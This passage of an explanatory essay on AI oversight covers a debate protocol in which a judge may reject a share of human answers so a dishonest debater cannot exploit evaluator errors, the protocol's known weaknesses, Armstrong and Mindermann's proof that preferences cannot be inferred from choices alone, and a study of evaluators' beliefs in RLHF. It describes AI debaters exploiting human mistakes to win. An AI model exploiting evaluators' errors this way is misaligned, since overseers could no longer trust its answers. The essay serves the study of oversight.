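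Nobody has to know which human answers are wrong, because Alice must be prepared for Bob to reject any of them. The rule also counters the trap in the earlier example, as long as the 1% limit is measured over ordinary questions. Bob can then reject the human answers to all of the troublesome 1%, even if those questions make up 40% of the debate. If the limit were measured over the questions in the debate, he could reject only one answer in a hundred, and most of the errors would stand.

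In practice, Bob can't write down a rule for every possible question. AISI suggests saving a copy of him, called Cliff, just after the debaters learn what the debate is about. Whenever they need to know whether the rule covers a question, they ask Cliff, then reset him so that he can't change the rule from one question to the next. To check that he isn't rejecting too much, they also ask him about a random sample of ordinary questions, which requires a developer to know the ordinary mix of questions. Cliff would also have to work out much of the debate in advance, and AISI isn't sure how to avoid that. It's also unclear how well the method works when the debaters' abilities are limited.

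Readers raised two objections in the comments. The first was that an experiment can't measure ε, since many important questions have no known answer to check people's answers against. One reply was that more resources can sometimes produce more accurate answers. A developer could give a sample of questions to teams of experts with plenty of time, then count how often ordinary evaluators disagree with the experts. This would reveal errors from haste or ignorance, but not errors the experts share, such as the nineteenth-century belief in the aether.

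Another suggestion was for a developer to raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This option, which "isn't amazing" according to the reply itself, provides as much protection as possible while still allowing useful progress. But it gives no reason to think that people's true error rate is below the chosen ε.

The other objection was that the decisive questions may be too rare. Suppose the debate is about whether a computer program will ever stop, and the debaters can consult an oracle that always answers such questions correctly. If the 1% limit applies to all possible programs, those relevant to the debate are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can reject every relevant answer. Alice will then lose unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

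The objection depends on Bob choosing his rule after he learns the topic, as he does in the version with Cliff. If he chose earlier, he couldn't aim the rule at one debate, but he would also find it harder to prepare for the errors that Alice might exploit. The protocol is therefore likely to reject many true statements about specialised subjects. A developer who only needs to avoid approving false statements could accept this, but it would be a serious problem for one who wants the AI's help with new research.

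### Separating errors from preferences

AISI's protocol allows for errors in unknown places. Correcting them would be easier if a developer could locate them from the evaluators' choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a developer can't do this from choices alone, however many there are.

They divide a person's behaviour into her reward function, which is what she wants, and her planner, which is how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. If an evaluator always chooses the longer of two answers, each row of the table explains all her choices equally well.

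| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | She picks the one she wants |
| Correct answers | She mistakes length for a sign of correctness |
| Short answers | She always picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the longer one out of habit |

A developer who trains a model on her choices would want it to give her long answers in the first case and correct ones in the second. Watching her judge another thousand pairs wouldn't show which explanation is right, since all four predict the same choices.

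When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that choosing the simplest doesn't solve the problem. Once a program can reproduce someone's behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add that she wants whatever she does, or that she wants nothing. It takes equally little to reverse both her wants and the way she acts on them, so that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always fails to get it. A sensible explanation of a real person has to include much more, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway her when she buys chocolate and how strongly when she buys wine. They therefore expect the sensible explanation to be longer than the absurd ones, though they argue for this only informally.

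A developer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people probably want or what counts as a mistake, to rule out the absurd explanations. A test with known answers relies on the assumption that evaluators want to pick the correct answer. Hardly anyone would dispute this for arithmetic, but it is less obvious when evaluators judge a reply to someone who is grieving, because they may reasonably prefer kindness to precision. Asking evaluators what they want is useful only if the developer also assumes that they know and will tell him, because their answers are also behaviour he has to interpret.

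People's preferences may still be knowable despite this result. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest ones, with enough data, will be enough to infer preferences. But a developer who picks the wrong assumptions may treat a real preference as an error and train the model to ignore it.

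Evaluators' beliefs about the model also make their choices harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator prefers that a robot take a long route rather than a short one along the edge of a cliff. She may care little about speed, or she may want the robot to be quick but think it steers badly. If training then makes the robot steer well and nobody tells her, she may keep choosing the long route even though she would now be happier with the short one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, report an experiment in which people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed the preferences they gave. Simple interventions changed those beliefs, so a developer may be able to reduce this problem by telling evaluators what the current model can do.
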